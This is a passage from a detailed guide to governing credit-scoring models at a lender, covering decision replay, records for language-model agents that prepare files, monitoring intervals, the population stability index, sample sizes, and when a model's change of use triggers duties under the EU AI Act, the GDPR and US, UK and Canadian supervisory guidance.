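| Score | Wrong model version, or a missing calibration | Store all the model's parts together |
| Outcome | Someone edited a rule without keeping the old one, such as a bankruptcy period of two years that is now three | Store dated rule sets |
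| Reasons | The explanation tool drew a new comparison group, or someone reworded a code | Store the group and the notice |

If a tester replays the kitchen refusal in March 2027 with a fresh bureau file, the model gives a risk of 12% and the system doesn't refuse, because the bureau has since added the missing limit. The tester might conclude that the software malfunctioned in December, even though it followed its rules using the data it had at the time.

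Han shows that a lender that keeps only the latest version of a model may be unable to reconstruct earlier decisions. Using home-equity credit data from FICO, Han fitted a simple model on 5,808 records, then refitted it on 7,745 without changing the code or the cut-offs. The two versions ranked applicants almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.7901 and 0.7899, but they gave different outcomes for 23 of 1,937 other applicants. The old version refused one of these applicants at an estimated risk of 55.8%, just above the refusal line of 55%. The new version estimated the risk at 54.9% and referred the applicant instead. A lender that had deleted the old version could not reproduce that refusal or test whether the reasons it gave were true.

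All 23 applicants were within 1.6 percentage points of a cut-off. A tester who compared only outcomes would need a large sample, or one drawn from applicants near the cut-offs, to notice the problem. Comparing exact scores is much quicker, because a new version will usually change nearly everyone's score slightly, even when the outcome stays the same. When scores are compared, a sample of 300 decisions is enough for most purposes. If all 300 scores match, the share of decisions that the lender can't reproduce is probably below 1%, which could still be up to 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions a year.

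A successful replay doesn't mean that the decision was good. Han had a small language model assess 32 real credit applications with its randomness switched off. The model gave identical answers every time and approved all 32, including 12 that the earlier credit model had refused. The lender has to judge the quality of decisions by other measures calculated from the same records, such as arrears and successful challenges.

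### When a language model or agent prepares the file

A past decision is harder to replay if a language model read the payslips or summarised the file for the reviewer, because the lender often rents the model from a company that can change it. Han ran 32 invented financial cases, some of them credit applications, through four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The most common answer to each case was the same in the first two releases. In later releases it changed in about three of the 32 cases, always towards the more cautious option. The newest release also did not accept the setting that earlier users had relied on to reduce randomness.

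Keeping the model version fixed helps but doesn't guarantee the same answer. A hosted model with a fixed release and randomness set to zero still departed from its usual answer once in 320 runs. Another, running on the provider's default settings, departed once in 960 runs, changing a clear credit approval to a referral and giving a plausible reason based on a single late payment. Han offers these as counterexamples, since one case is too few to estimate a rate.

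The arrangement of agents also affects decisions. With the same small model and the same cases, a single agent and a chain of ten agents agreed on only 16 of 32 decisions. If the first agent's summary leaves out part of the applicant's income, every later agent works from the wrong figure. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the related point that when several agents share a decision, no single log contains all of it.

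The lender should store every document the agent received, every response from its tools, every text that one agent passed to another, and the model's version and settings. If an agent extracts an income of 2,600 from a payslip, the record should include the payslip, the number, and whether the reviewer opened the payslip. Someone who wasn't involved can then check the agent's work even when nobody can rerun the agent. If a provider won't preserve the old version, Han advises running the model in-house or giving it less authority.

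For lending, giving the agent less authority seems the better default. The credit model can work from figures that a reviewer or ordinary software has checked, while the agent's summary stays in a separate field marked as generated text. Tiwari also keeps the score, the policy documents and the generated text apart for the human reviewer. American banks have little official advice on this because, as Han notes, the model risk guidance that regulators issued in 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

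### The product and the approved use

Two fields near the top of the sample record, the product and the approved use, are easy to leave out while the lender has only one product. The product field records what the applicant asked for. The approved-use field records the use for which the lender documented and approved the model, and refers to the approval itself. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, and Article 12 requires logs partly to help identify changes to that purpose that nobody planned for when first assessing the system.

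Suppose the invented lender starts using the same model for a second product and doesn't record which product each decision was for. On the personal loans, 180 of 900 challenges succeed (20%), and on the second product, 150 of 300 succeed (50%). The lender sees only the combined figure, 330 of 1,200 (27.5%), and may decide that its reviewers have become a little more generous, when half of the challenged refusals on the second product were wrong.

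Analysts may not be able to separate the two groups afterwards, because the model version, inputs and score look the same and an 8,000 loan over 36 months could belong to either product. Any new model trained on the mixed records would also treat the two kinds of loan as one. The software should therefore copy the product from the application form and look up the approved use in the lender's register of approvals. Neither field should have a default value, because a default of "personal loan" would mislabel every application for the second product.

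## Deciding how often to review the controls

Suppose the credit bureau changes its software, and card limits go missing from the files of 2% of the invented lender's applicants. The lender receives 400 applications a working day, so the fault affects eight people a day. If the lender checks its data weekly, the fault affects about 40 people before anyone notices. With quarterly checks it affects 500, and with yearly checks 2,000.

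The right interval for each check depends on how quickly harm builds up and how many cases it takes to see a change. Checking more often can mislead reviewers, because small counts vary by chance. The lender decides about 18 challenges a week, and three or four succeed. Even if nothing has changed, seven or more will succeed in two or three weeks of the year.

### Who sets the interval

The 2011 guidance on model risk, in the FDIC (2024) version, said that American banks should review each model "at least annually" and that repeating the full validation at a fixed interval was good practice. In October 2025 the OCC (2025) said that it didn't require community banks to validate models every year. The consultancy KPMG points out that the April 2026 guidance drops the annual review. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the timing and frequency of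 validation vary with the model's purpose and method, how often and how much the bank changes it, and the limits of the data.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, also names no interval. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) covers only firms approved to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. The PRA expects these firms to sort their models into tiers and to match the frequency of monitoring and revalidation to the tier.

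The ICO expects employers who automate hiring decisions to review them for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Lenders could reasonably do the same. For ordinary monitoring, Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for small British lenders, says that most lenders produce reports monthly, though a committee may assess them only quarterly.

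The invented lender might settle on this:

| When | What the lender checks | What forces an earlier check |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | Missing data, a complete record, reasons that match the decision | Any failure, which holds the application for a reviewer |
| Weekly | Referral rate, time per referral, mix of reason codes | New software at the lender or the bureau |
| Quarterly | Overrides, reviewers' agreement with the score, challenges, applicant mix, early arrears | A weekly limit crossed twice running, or several successful challenges with the same cause |
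| Yearly | Full validation, 12-month arrears, cut-offs, override policy, replay of stored decisions | A new model version or data source, a change in the law, a recession, or use of the model for another loan |

The lender has to write down beforehand what triggers an early review. Otherwise the people who made a change could argue afterwards that it was too small to count. FinRegLab reports that banks typically define in advance which "significant" changes call for more validation. An early review shouldn't delay the next scheduled one unless it checked the same things.

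Checks should also be more frequent just after a launch. *Effective Monitoring for Machine Learning Models in Consumer Lending* (2025), a paper by the consultancy Broadstone, describes a lender whose credit bureau settings differed between the test system and the live one. Testing missed the difference, but a weekly report caught it. At another lender, the code took a minimum where it should have taken a maximum, so one input was always zero. Nobody noticed for a long time, and the lender underpriced several batches of loans.

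### What each measure detects

| Measure | Ordinary level at the invented lender | What a change may mean | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 15% of applications | A data fault, or different applicants | Days |
| Override rate | 2% below 600, 1% from 700 up | A model that misses something, or staff doing favours | Weeks |
| Reviewers' agreement with the score | 80% of referrals | If it rises, reviewers may be following the score; if it falls, the model may be getting worse | Weeks |
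| Time per referral | 13 minutes | If it falls, too few reviewers or careless reading | Days |
| Challenge rate | 3% of automatic refusals | Clearer notices, or an error that applicants can see | Weeks |
| Reversal rate | 20% of challenges | More wrong refusals, or more generous reviewers | Months |
| Mix of reason codes | Card use comes first in 20% of refusals | A fault in one input, or different applicants | Days |
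| Applicant mix | 30% below 600, 15% in the middle band, 55% from 700 up | Different applicants, or a change in how the data describe them | Weeks |
| Serious arrears | The rate for each score band | A model or cut-off that no longer works | A year or more |

Agreement here means that reviewers approve referrals from the upper half of the middle band and refuse those from the lower half.

Lenders already produce reason codes for every refusal, so tracking the mix of reasons takes almost no extra work. FinRegLab says that some banks watch this mix for signs that their applicants are changing. Tracking it would also expose the missing card limits if the fault were large enough. If card use were the first reason listed in 26% of one week's 600 refusals instead of the usual 20%, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the lender should check the raw data before the model.

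Each measure needs limits beyond which staff investigate. The lender can calculate some of these limits. With 2,000 applications a week, for example, chance alone would rarely move a 15% referral rate by more than 2.5 percentage points, so 12.5% and 17.5% are workable limits. For other measures, managers have to decide how much change would worry them. Fair4All Finance gives the example of a 10% relative drop in how well a scorecard ranks applicants.

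### Arrears arrive a year late

In January 2027 the invented lender can calculate 12-month arrears for the loans it made in 2025, which are about 18 months old on average. The figure reflects the cut-offs, reviewers and override policy of 2025, whatever the lender has changed since. If reviewers began to rush their work in March 2026, the effect won't show in the yearly figure until January 2028.

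Fair4All Finance suggests using a shorter measure alongside the full one, such as two missed payments within six months. That halves the delay. The lender should first check on older loans that early missed payments predicted serious arrears. Even then, the measure can't catch a borrower who loses a job in month nine.

Low arrears are also a poor reason to put off a review. The 2011 guidance called validation an important check while the economy is doing well, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. It also observed that people are less likely to challenge a result that favours them.

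### The population stability index

The mix of applicants is visible at once, so lenders watch it while they wait for the arrears. The usual tool is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share in a reference period, often the sample behind the model:

index = sum over score bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

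Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds a positive amount whether its share has grown or shrunk, so changes in different bands can't cancel out. The index is zero only if every share is the same as before.

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, all automatic refusals are for scores below 600, and that the economy weakens over one quarter:

| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution |
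|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 30% | 36% | 0.011 |
| 600 to 699 | 15% | 18% | 0.005 |
| 700 and above | 55% | 46% | 0.016 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.032 |

By convention, an index below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 a small one, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. The 0.032 here is well below the first threshold, and even shares of 40%, 20% and 40% would raise the index to only 0.09. Analysts usually use about ten bands, which tends to give a somewhat higher figure than three. Yet the lender refused 1,500 more people than usual that quarter, and its reviewers received 750 more referrals. At 13 minutes each, those referrals take about 160 hours, but the three reviewers had only about 125 hours to spare. The weekly limit on the referral rate would have caught this.

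The customary levels have little theory behind them. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that lenders use them without considering how often they would raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain that how high the index can rise by chance depends on the number of applicants and the number of bands, which the fixed levels don't account for. With ten bands and 100 applicants, chance alone pushes the index above about 0.17 one time in 20. With 25,000 applicants, that threshold falls to about 0.0007. A warning level of 0.10 is therefore too low for a small group and, as a test of whether anything has changed, far too high for a large one.

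*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) shows that the index can give false alarms when groups are small. The experiment drew daily batches from an unchanged dataset on people's incomes for 30 days and raised an alarm when the index passed 0.2. With 50 records a day, the index gave a false alarm on all 30 days. It gave false alarms on an average of 29 days with 100 records, about 12 with 150 and fewer than two with 200. The invented lender's 400 applications a day look safe by that standard, but a group that makes up an eighth of them, or 50 a day, would constantly set off false alarms if the lender calculated its index daily. Pooling a month of applications would prevent most of them.

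Sparse bands can also distort the index. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single band can dominate it. If a band grew from 0.1% of applicants to 2%, that band alone would contribute 0.057, more than the total in the table. If a band is empty in one period and occupied in the other, the index is infinite.

The index is still useful, but a lender should choose its own warning levels. To estimate how much the index varies by chance, the lender can draw many random samples of the right size from the old shares and calculate the index for each, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe. For a large lender, this gives only a minimum warning level, because with enough applicants even a trivial change exceeds what chance would produce. The upper limit should depend on consequences, such as how far the applicant mix can shift before the reviewers run out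 of time.

Lenders also need to find out what caused an alarm before they change the model. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that checks everybody's credit file for marketing. Every applicant then has an extra recent search on file and looks riskier, though nobody's ability to repay has changed. For models with hundreds of inputs, FinRegLab reports that tracking an index for every input can lead banks to investigate many changes that hardly affect the score, so banks may give more weight to the inputs that matter most.

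Staff who are tired of false alarms will want to raise the threshold. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for medical risk models, measured the effect of doing so in tests on diabetes and sepsis. A high enough threshold removed all the false alarms, but as the threshold rose, the average delay before the monitor detected a real change grew from 1.25 monitoring periods to 5.25. During that delay, the degraded model would have kept scoring patients. A lender can test its own thresholds on past data in which it knows something went wrong. If the alarm would not have gone off, the threshold is too high.

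### How many cases to check

Some errors appear only when a second person reads the file. A lender can't reread everything, so it needs to know what a sample can prove. If 5% of all files contain an error, the chance that 59 randomly chosen files contain none is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

A clean sample of 59 files is therefore good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5%. Equally good evidence of a rate below 1%, as in the replay test, requires a clean sample of 299 files, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%. At 12 minutes a file, reviewing the smaller sample takes about 12 hours and the larger one about 60.

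This works only if every file is clean. After finding one error, the lender can't draw another 59 files and report the better result. It would need 93 files with no more than that one error to make the same claim. A good process will often fail the test. If 1% of files contain an error, a sample of 59 will include at least one of them 45% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error. The invented lender's reviewers caught only 60% of the planted errors that hurt applicants. With a checker who catches that share, 59 clean files can support only an error rate below about 8%.

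The bigger weakness is that the sample can miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose 5% of the 15,000 referrals, or 750 a year, come from people who recently moved from abroad, and reviewers misread the foreign documents in 40% of those files, making 300 mistakes a year. If the other files are all correct, the overall error rate is only 2%, and a yearly sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing no errors. The sample will include about three people from the group. Even if all three files are correct, they show only that the group's error rate is probably below 63%.

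The lender should draw a separate sample of 59 from each group it has reason to worry about. Each sample takes 12 hours. The lender could spread the work over the year, so that a problem that begins in February might show up before December.

### Reviews that change nothing

If managers see only the agreement rate, they can easily mistake careless review for a better model. Suppose that over a year the invented lender's reviewers go from agreeing with the score on 80% of referrals to agreeing on 98%. Over the same year, their time per referral falls from 13 minutes to five, and they catch 15 of the 50 planted errors that hurt applicants, down from 30. The reviewers are agreeing more often because they have stopped reading the files closely. A lender should always report the agreement rate together with the time per referral and the catch rate.

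A review can also take place on schedule, find the right problem and still have no effect. For example, a quarterly committee might note three times running that reviewers are short of time, when only the finance department can approve a new hire. The 2026 guidance says that the people who challenge a model need enough standing and influence to bring about changes. The 2011 text suggested checking this by looking for instances where the bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. A lender can test its committee the same way, by listing what the last four meetings changed.

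Each trigger should therefore come with a response and the name of someone who can order it. When a model performs badly, the PRA suggests allowing it only under strict controls or banning it for particular purposes, and says any exception should be temporary. At the invented lender, the head of the review team could be allowed to hold every automatic refusal that involves a missing card limit until the bureau fixes the fault. That would delay decisions for eight people a day, and the team could ask each of them for a card statement.

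## Recognising that a model's use has changed

The invented lender's timetable requires an early validation if someone uses the model for another type of loan, but this only works if somebody notices the new use. A new version of a model has a version number and test results, and the analysts who built it know about it. But a new use may begin when the marketing team signs a contract, while the model stays at version 5.2.

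A change of use means applying a model to a product, population, decision or purpose outside those for which the lender approved it. The comparison is with the written approval, so a lender whose approval says only "credit scoring" will never find a change. A usable approval for the invented lender might read: "36-month personal loans of up to 15,000, for consumers in Ireland who apply on our own website, to approve, refer or refuse, with a cut-off between 580 and 620." Six kinds of change would then stand out:

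| Change | Example | What stops being true |
|---|---|---|
| New product | The loan model scores credit card applications | The estimate describes loans with fixed monthly payments |
| New population | The lender advertises to students | People like the applicants were in the old accounts behind the model |
| New channel | A comparison website sends applicants | Applicants chose this lender before they saw other offers |
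| New decision | A model that set prices starts to refuse people, or one for new loans starts to cut card limits | A mistake costs the applicant what it used to cost |
| New legal regime | The lender opens in Spain | The notices and safeguards fit the national law |
| New owner | A sister company takes over the model | The people using it know its limits |

### Changes that leave the code alone

A new credit card needs a budget and a launch date, so somebody will probably ask whether the model suits it. Other changes can happen without anyone asking. Suppose a comparison website starts to supply 20,000 of the invented lender's 100,000 applications. Of these applicants, 45% score below 600, 20% fall in the middle band and 35% score 700 or more, compared with the usual 30%, 15% and 55%. Across all applications, the shares move only to 33%, 16% and 51%, and the population stability index is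 below 0.01, too low to trigger an alert. The index is 0.17 for the website's applicants alone, which counts as a change by the usual convention.

Even that figure covers only the scores. People who compare offers tend to take the cheapest, so the lender will win many applicants whom its rivals wanted to charge more, sometimes because the rivals had information about them that the lender lacked. A score of 720 from the website may then carry more risk than a 720 from the lender's own form, and the difference will take a year to appear in the arrears.

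It is even easier to miss that a model is being used for a new decision, because its output stays the same. Suppose another lender uses a model only to set interest rates, until a manager decides to refuse anyone whose rate would be 15% or more. The kitchen applicant's missing card limit raised the estimated risk from 12% to 22%. If that moved the rate from 10% to 15%, the mistake would cost about 690 in extra interest on 8,000 over three years. After the manager's decision, the same mistake would lead the lender to refuse the loan. In Ohio the lender would also have to send an adverse action notice, which it didn't have to send to someone who accepted the higher rate.

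Cutting existing customers' limits differs even more from judging new loans. These customers haven't applied for anything, so the lender has no new application form and their recorded income may be years old. A cut can also make a customer look riskier, which then seems to justify the cut. A customer who owes 900 on a card with a limit of 5,000 is using 18% of their credit. If the lender cuts the limit to 1,000, they are using 90%, and both the lender's model and other lenders' models will rate them as riskier next time.

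Sometimes only the law changes, as it did on 20 November 2026, when Irish applicants gained the right to a review even after a reviewer had refused them.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes the same problem in hiring. A company buys software that ranks job candidates, and its personnel department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings screen. The risks may change even though nobody has touched the code or training data. A lender can deal with cut-offs by approving a range, as in the example above, and treating any move outside it as a new decision.

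Lenders miss changes in a model's use because they usually build their checks around software releases. A replay test won't reveal a new use, since the same data still give the same score. It works better to ask whether the use has changed whenever an event could create a new one, such as a product launch, a contract with a broker or website, a change to lending policy, a move into another country or the sale of a business. The software can also look up each application's product, channel, country and type of decision in the register of approvals, and hold any application whose combination isn't there.

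A recession alters who applies for credit and how they repay, but it is not a change of use, and the ordinary reviews exist to catch its effects. A fair test for a change of use is whether the lender could have asked someone to approve it beforehand, as it could have for the comparison website but not for the recession.

### What bank supervisors expect

The US Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7 in April 2026, recommends that a bank extending a model beyond its original application consider additional analysis of the new use and its limitations, along with "review of existing controls". This review covers more than the model. A bank might find that its loan score ranks card applicants well but still have reviewers, reason codes and override limits designed for loans.

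The guidance isn't enforceable, though supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies think the guidance may also matter to banks below its $30 billion threshold that have unusually widespread or complex models or do more than traditional community banking. The invented lender makes about 62,500 loans a year, so even at 8,000 each it would lend only 500 million.

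SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that moves a document-reading agent from mortgages to personal loans has to rely on its own governance. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, so it doesn't cover a bankruptcy rule that a bank copies from one product to another. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general and so better fits a wrongly refused applicant's loss.

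The British regulator's principles for banks that use their own capital models are more useful for finding unnoticed changes in use. Under these principles, a bank's list of models should record each model's intended and actual use, and the limits within which it should perform acceptably. Comparing the two uses would show that the pricing model was now being used to refuse people, provided whoever fills in the list asks the staff who run the product instead of copying last year's entry.

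Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. It has no size threshold like the American one, though institutions can scale their controls to the risk. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, and it covers a model from the reason for building it through to its retirement. Unlike the American agencies, the British and Canadian supervisors expect firms to follow their guidance.

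### How a user becomes a provider under the AI Act

In the EU, a change of use can move the builder's duties onto the company that uses the system. The AI Act calls the builder the provider, and its duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the three ways in which Article 25 turns a user or another third party into the provider:

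1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. A conformity assessment is the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes into use. For credit scoring, the provider carries out this check without an outside body.

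A lender that buys a scoring model can work through Article 25 in this order:

1. Read the vendor's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes there, including the specific context and conditions. If the vendor sells the model for "consumer credit", card applications are inside it. If the vendor sells it for "personal loans", they aren't.
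2. Decide whether the system was high-risk before the change and whether it will be afterwards.
3. If it becomes high-risk, the lender is now its provider.
4. If it was high-risk all along, decide whether the change is a substantial modification. If it is, the lender is again the provider.

A lender that becomes a provider takes on heavy duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists managing the system's risks, writing detailed technical documentation, declaring conformity, affixing the CE mark and registering the system in an EU database. It adds that the documentation is harder to compile after development than during it, and a lender that discovers it has become a provider will have to compile it afterwards. The lender will also have few technical standards to follow. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality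 management, had been published, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The original provider must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require the company making the change to tell the original provider, which may therefore first learn of the new use when the lender asks for its documents.

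The invented lender built its own model and is already the provider, so Article 25 makes no difference to it. But a substantially modified system still counts as new and requires a new conformity assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

### Pricing, capital and fraud models

Whether a system was high-risk before the change depends on fine distinctions in the Commission's draft. It reads the entry for creditworthiness and credit scores like this:

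| Use of the system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Sets the price only, even with data from a credit assessment | No |
| Assesses creditworthiness and sets the price in one integrated process | Yes |
| Calculates a bank's capital requirements only | No |
| Calculates capital requirements and scores applicants | Yes |
| Detects fraud as its main purpose, even if the result feeds the credit decision | No |
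| Tracks existing loans solely for internal prudential purposes | No |
| Scores companies from their accounts | No |
| Decides on travel loans, premium credit cards or margin credit only | No |

A single decision by a manager can change a system's risk class. A pricing model becomes high-risk the day the lender starts using it to refuse people. So does a model for travel loans when the lender lets customers spend the money on anything. A system that tracks existing loans probably becomes high-risk when the lender uses it to cut card limits. The European Commission lists extending a credit line or card limit among the essential services and doesn't mention cuts, but cutting a limit based on an estimate of whether someone will repay is, on any ordinary reading, an evaluation of their creditworthiness. Having a person approve each decision doesn't change the class, because the class depends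 only on what the system is for.

The treatment of pricing is the weakest part of the draft. Quoting someone 60% interest a year is effectively a refusal, yet the draft would leave a system that does this outside the high-risk class as long as it only sets prices. Splitting one system into a scoring program and a pricing program shouldn't avoid the classification, because the Commission also treats several systems as one when their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. It is unclear how that fits with the exemption for pricing that relies on a credit assessment.

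Fraud models also need watching, because the exception for them applies only while detecting fraud is their main purpose. If a lender finds that its fraud score also predicts arrears and starts refusing people with middling scores who show no sign of fraud, it is judging creditworthiness with a system it never assessed for that purpose.

All of this could still change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called it a draft on 12 November, and no final version had appeared by early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. Even then the guidelines won't bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

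The Act applies to models in service before 2 December 2027 only after a significant change in their design. That test applies to each type and model, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A lender could argue that using the same code for another product doesn't change the design. The draft weakens that argument by treating the definition of a material change in the EU's rules on banks' capital models as relevant. Under those rules, extending a rating system to another type of product can require the supervisor's permission. The old pricing model probably has a weaker claim to this exemption, because it wasn't a high-risk system when the date passed and became one only through its new use.

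### From personal loans to credit cards

The hard case is moving a model between two products in the same class. Suppose the example lender assessed its model for 36-month personal loans and now wants to use it to score credit card applicants. Both uses involve evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, so the system is high-risk before and after, and the only question is whether the move is a substantial modification.

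CERRE thinks that a shift from one use on the Act's list to another can generally count as substantial, but finds the law ambiguous when a purpose widens within a single listed use. In its hiring example, a company buys a system to rank candidates for entry-level shop jobs, then extends it to every job the company advertises. CERRE does not decide whether this change is substantial and asks the Commission for guidance.

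Moving a model from personal loans to cards can change its intended purpose, because that purpose includes the context and conditions of use. A personal loan has a fixed sum and an end date, while a card holder can borrow again every month for years. A lender that wrote "36-month personal loans" in its documentation has described a context that cards don't fit. There is still a reasonable case that cards don't count, since the list describes the purpose as evaluating creditworthiness, and that hasn't changed. CERRE also warns that too broad a reading would discourage companies from improving their systems by making them fear another round of compliance. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or gave input to the series the paper appeared in, though its author is solely responsible for the conclusions.)

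The move to cards probably counts as substantial anyway under the other half of the definition, which covers changes that affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, including accuracy. The lender has measured how well the model ranks loan applicants, but not card applicants. It can't show that accuracy is unaffected without testing the model on card applicants, and that testing is a good part of the new assessment. The lender should therefore treat the move as a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered cards.

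This lets lenders choose how broadly to describe a model's purpose when they first assess it. If the invented lender describes the purpose as "consumer credit up to 100,000", later moves between products will fall within it, but the lender needs evidence for every product the description covers. A narrow description needs less evidence at the start but requires a new assessment each time the model moves to another product. A lender with one product and no data on others can support only the narrow description.

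### Data that people gave for another purpose

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must specify the purposes for which it collects personal data and can't later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. Someone who applies for a card gives their data for a decision about a card, so scoring them with a model built for another product doesn't change the purpose. The purpose does change when the lender uses earlier borrowers' repayment records to test or refit the model for cards, or uses existing customers' data to review their limits.

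Unless consent or a specific law covers the new purpose, Article 6(4) requires the lender to consider five things: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. Testing a card model on old loan records does fairly well on all five. The purposes are close, and the testing decides nothing about any individual borrower. Using the records to cut card limits does worse on consequences, because one late payment on an old loan could now reduce someone's limit. Selling the records to landlords for choosing tenants would almost certainly fail the Article 6(4) test. Britain has moved its version of the test to a new Article 8A with much the same factors.

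Even if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the lender has to tell people about it before the new use starts. An automated limit cut also needs its own exception under Article 22, and the lender can't rely on the one it used for loan applications. It would have to show that automating the cut is necessary for the card contract, which is difficult if staff could review the account first. The lender's agreement with the credit bureau may also forbid the reuse.

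American law restricts the purposes for which lenders can use data mainly by regulating access to credit bureau reports. A lender can obtain a consumer's report only for a permissible purpose, and reviewing an existing account is one, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act is much less of an obstacle to cutting credit limits than the GDPR is.

A lender that refuses people automatically also needs a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to those people and the measures to address those risks. Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires the lender to review it at least when the risk changes. A new use will usually change the risk, since it alters who is affected or how much a mistake harms them. Article 27 of the AI Act, in its 2024 text, also requires companies that use credit-scoring systems to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. They must describe the process in which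 they use the system and the categories of people it affects, and update the assessment when either changes.

### Sorting five reuses

Four questions sort most cases:

1. Does the written approval cover this product, these applicants, this channel, this decision, this country and this company?
2. Does the system now judge the creditworthiness of individuals, and did it before?
3. If it did before, did the original assessment foresee the new use?
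4. Did people give their data for this purpose, or for one close to it?

A "no" to question 1 is enough to reopen the controls, wherever the lender operates. The other three show which extra duties apply in the EU:

| Reuse | Approval covers it? | AI Act, from December 2027 | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts refit the model on last year's personal loans | Yes | Routine if the assessment planned for it | Close purpose | Validate the new version; no change of use |
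| A comparison website sends 20,000 applicants | No, only the lender's own website | Still high-risk; substantial if accuracy suffers | Given for a loan | Change of use |
| The loan model scores card applicants | No | Still high-risk; probably substantial | Old loan records need the compatibility test | Change of use |
| The pricing model starts to refuse people | No | Becomes high-risk | Given for a loan, but the notice must mention refusals | Change of use |
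| A sister company in Spain uses the model under its own name | No | The sister company becomes the provider | Sharing old records needs its own legal basis | Change of use |

The website is the change that lenders are most likely to approve without a review, because the product, the country and the model all stay the same. The review will be short if the website's applicants repay like other applicants with the same scores, but the lender can't know whether they do until it checks.

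The refit is routine only while each new version stays close to the one the lender approved. Ten small updates in three years can produce a very different model, even if none of them looked important. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, and accepts that this would be a burden. A lender can make this check at the yearly validation by comparing the model and its current use with the original approval instead of with last year's version.

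## Rebuilding the controls for a new lending product

The invented lender's managers now want to offer checkout credit. A shopper on a partner shop's website chooses to pay in instalments, the lender pays the shop at once, and the shopper repays the lender within six months. Purchases range from €50 to €1,500. The managers expect 400,000 applications a year, four times as many as for personal loans. They plan to use the same credit model with the same cut-offs, refusing anyone scoring below 600 and approving anyone scoring 700 or more.

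The shoppers' scores are somewhat lower than those of the personal loan applicants:

| Score band | Personal loans | Checkout credit | Checkout applications | Result under the old cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 550 | 10% | 12% | 48,000 | Refusal |
| 550 to 599 | 20% | 23% | 92,000 | Refusal |
| 600 to 699 | 15% | 25% | 100,000 | Referral |
| 700 to 779 | 35% | 28% | 112,000 | Approval |
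| 780 and above | 20% | 12% | 48,000 | Approval |

That makes 140,000 automatic refusals, 100,000 referrals and 160,000 automatic approvals a year. The population stability index is about 0.12, just above the usual 0.10 threshold for a moderate change and well below the 0.25 threshold for a severe one.

The staffing formula gives a very different answer of 22,800 hours, or 15.2 reviewers, compared with 3,600 hours and 2.4 reviewers for personal loans. Referrals take 20,000 of the 22,800 hours, at 12 minutes each. Challenges take the other 2,800, assuming that 3% of refused shoppers challenge the decision, as with personal loans. That makes 4,200 challenges at 40 minutes each. Four times the volume would account for 14,400 of the total hours. The remaining 8,400 come from the change in the mix of scores, which the index rates as only moderate.

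If the managers assigned the same 2.4 reviewers only to checkout credit, and its challenges were handled first, the reviewers would have 800 hours left for 100,000 referrals, or about 29 seconds per referral.

### What happens when lenders move a credit model

Suryanto, Mahidadia and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Risk Modeling Using Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation*, trained neural networks on Lending Club loans that people took out to pay off credit cards or consolidate debts. They then tested the networks on loans to small businesses. They measured ranking with the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows Suryanto and colleagues' average results as the data covered more years:

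| Small-business loans available | Old model, unchanged | New model, built only on small-business loans | Old model, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
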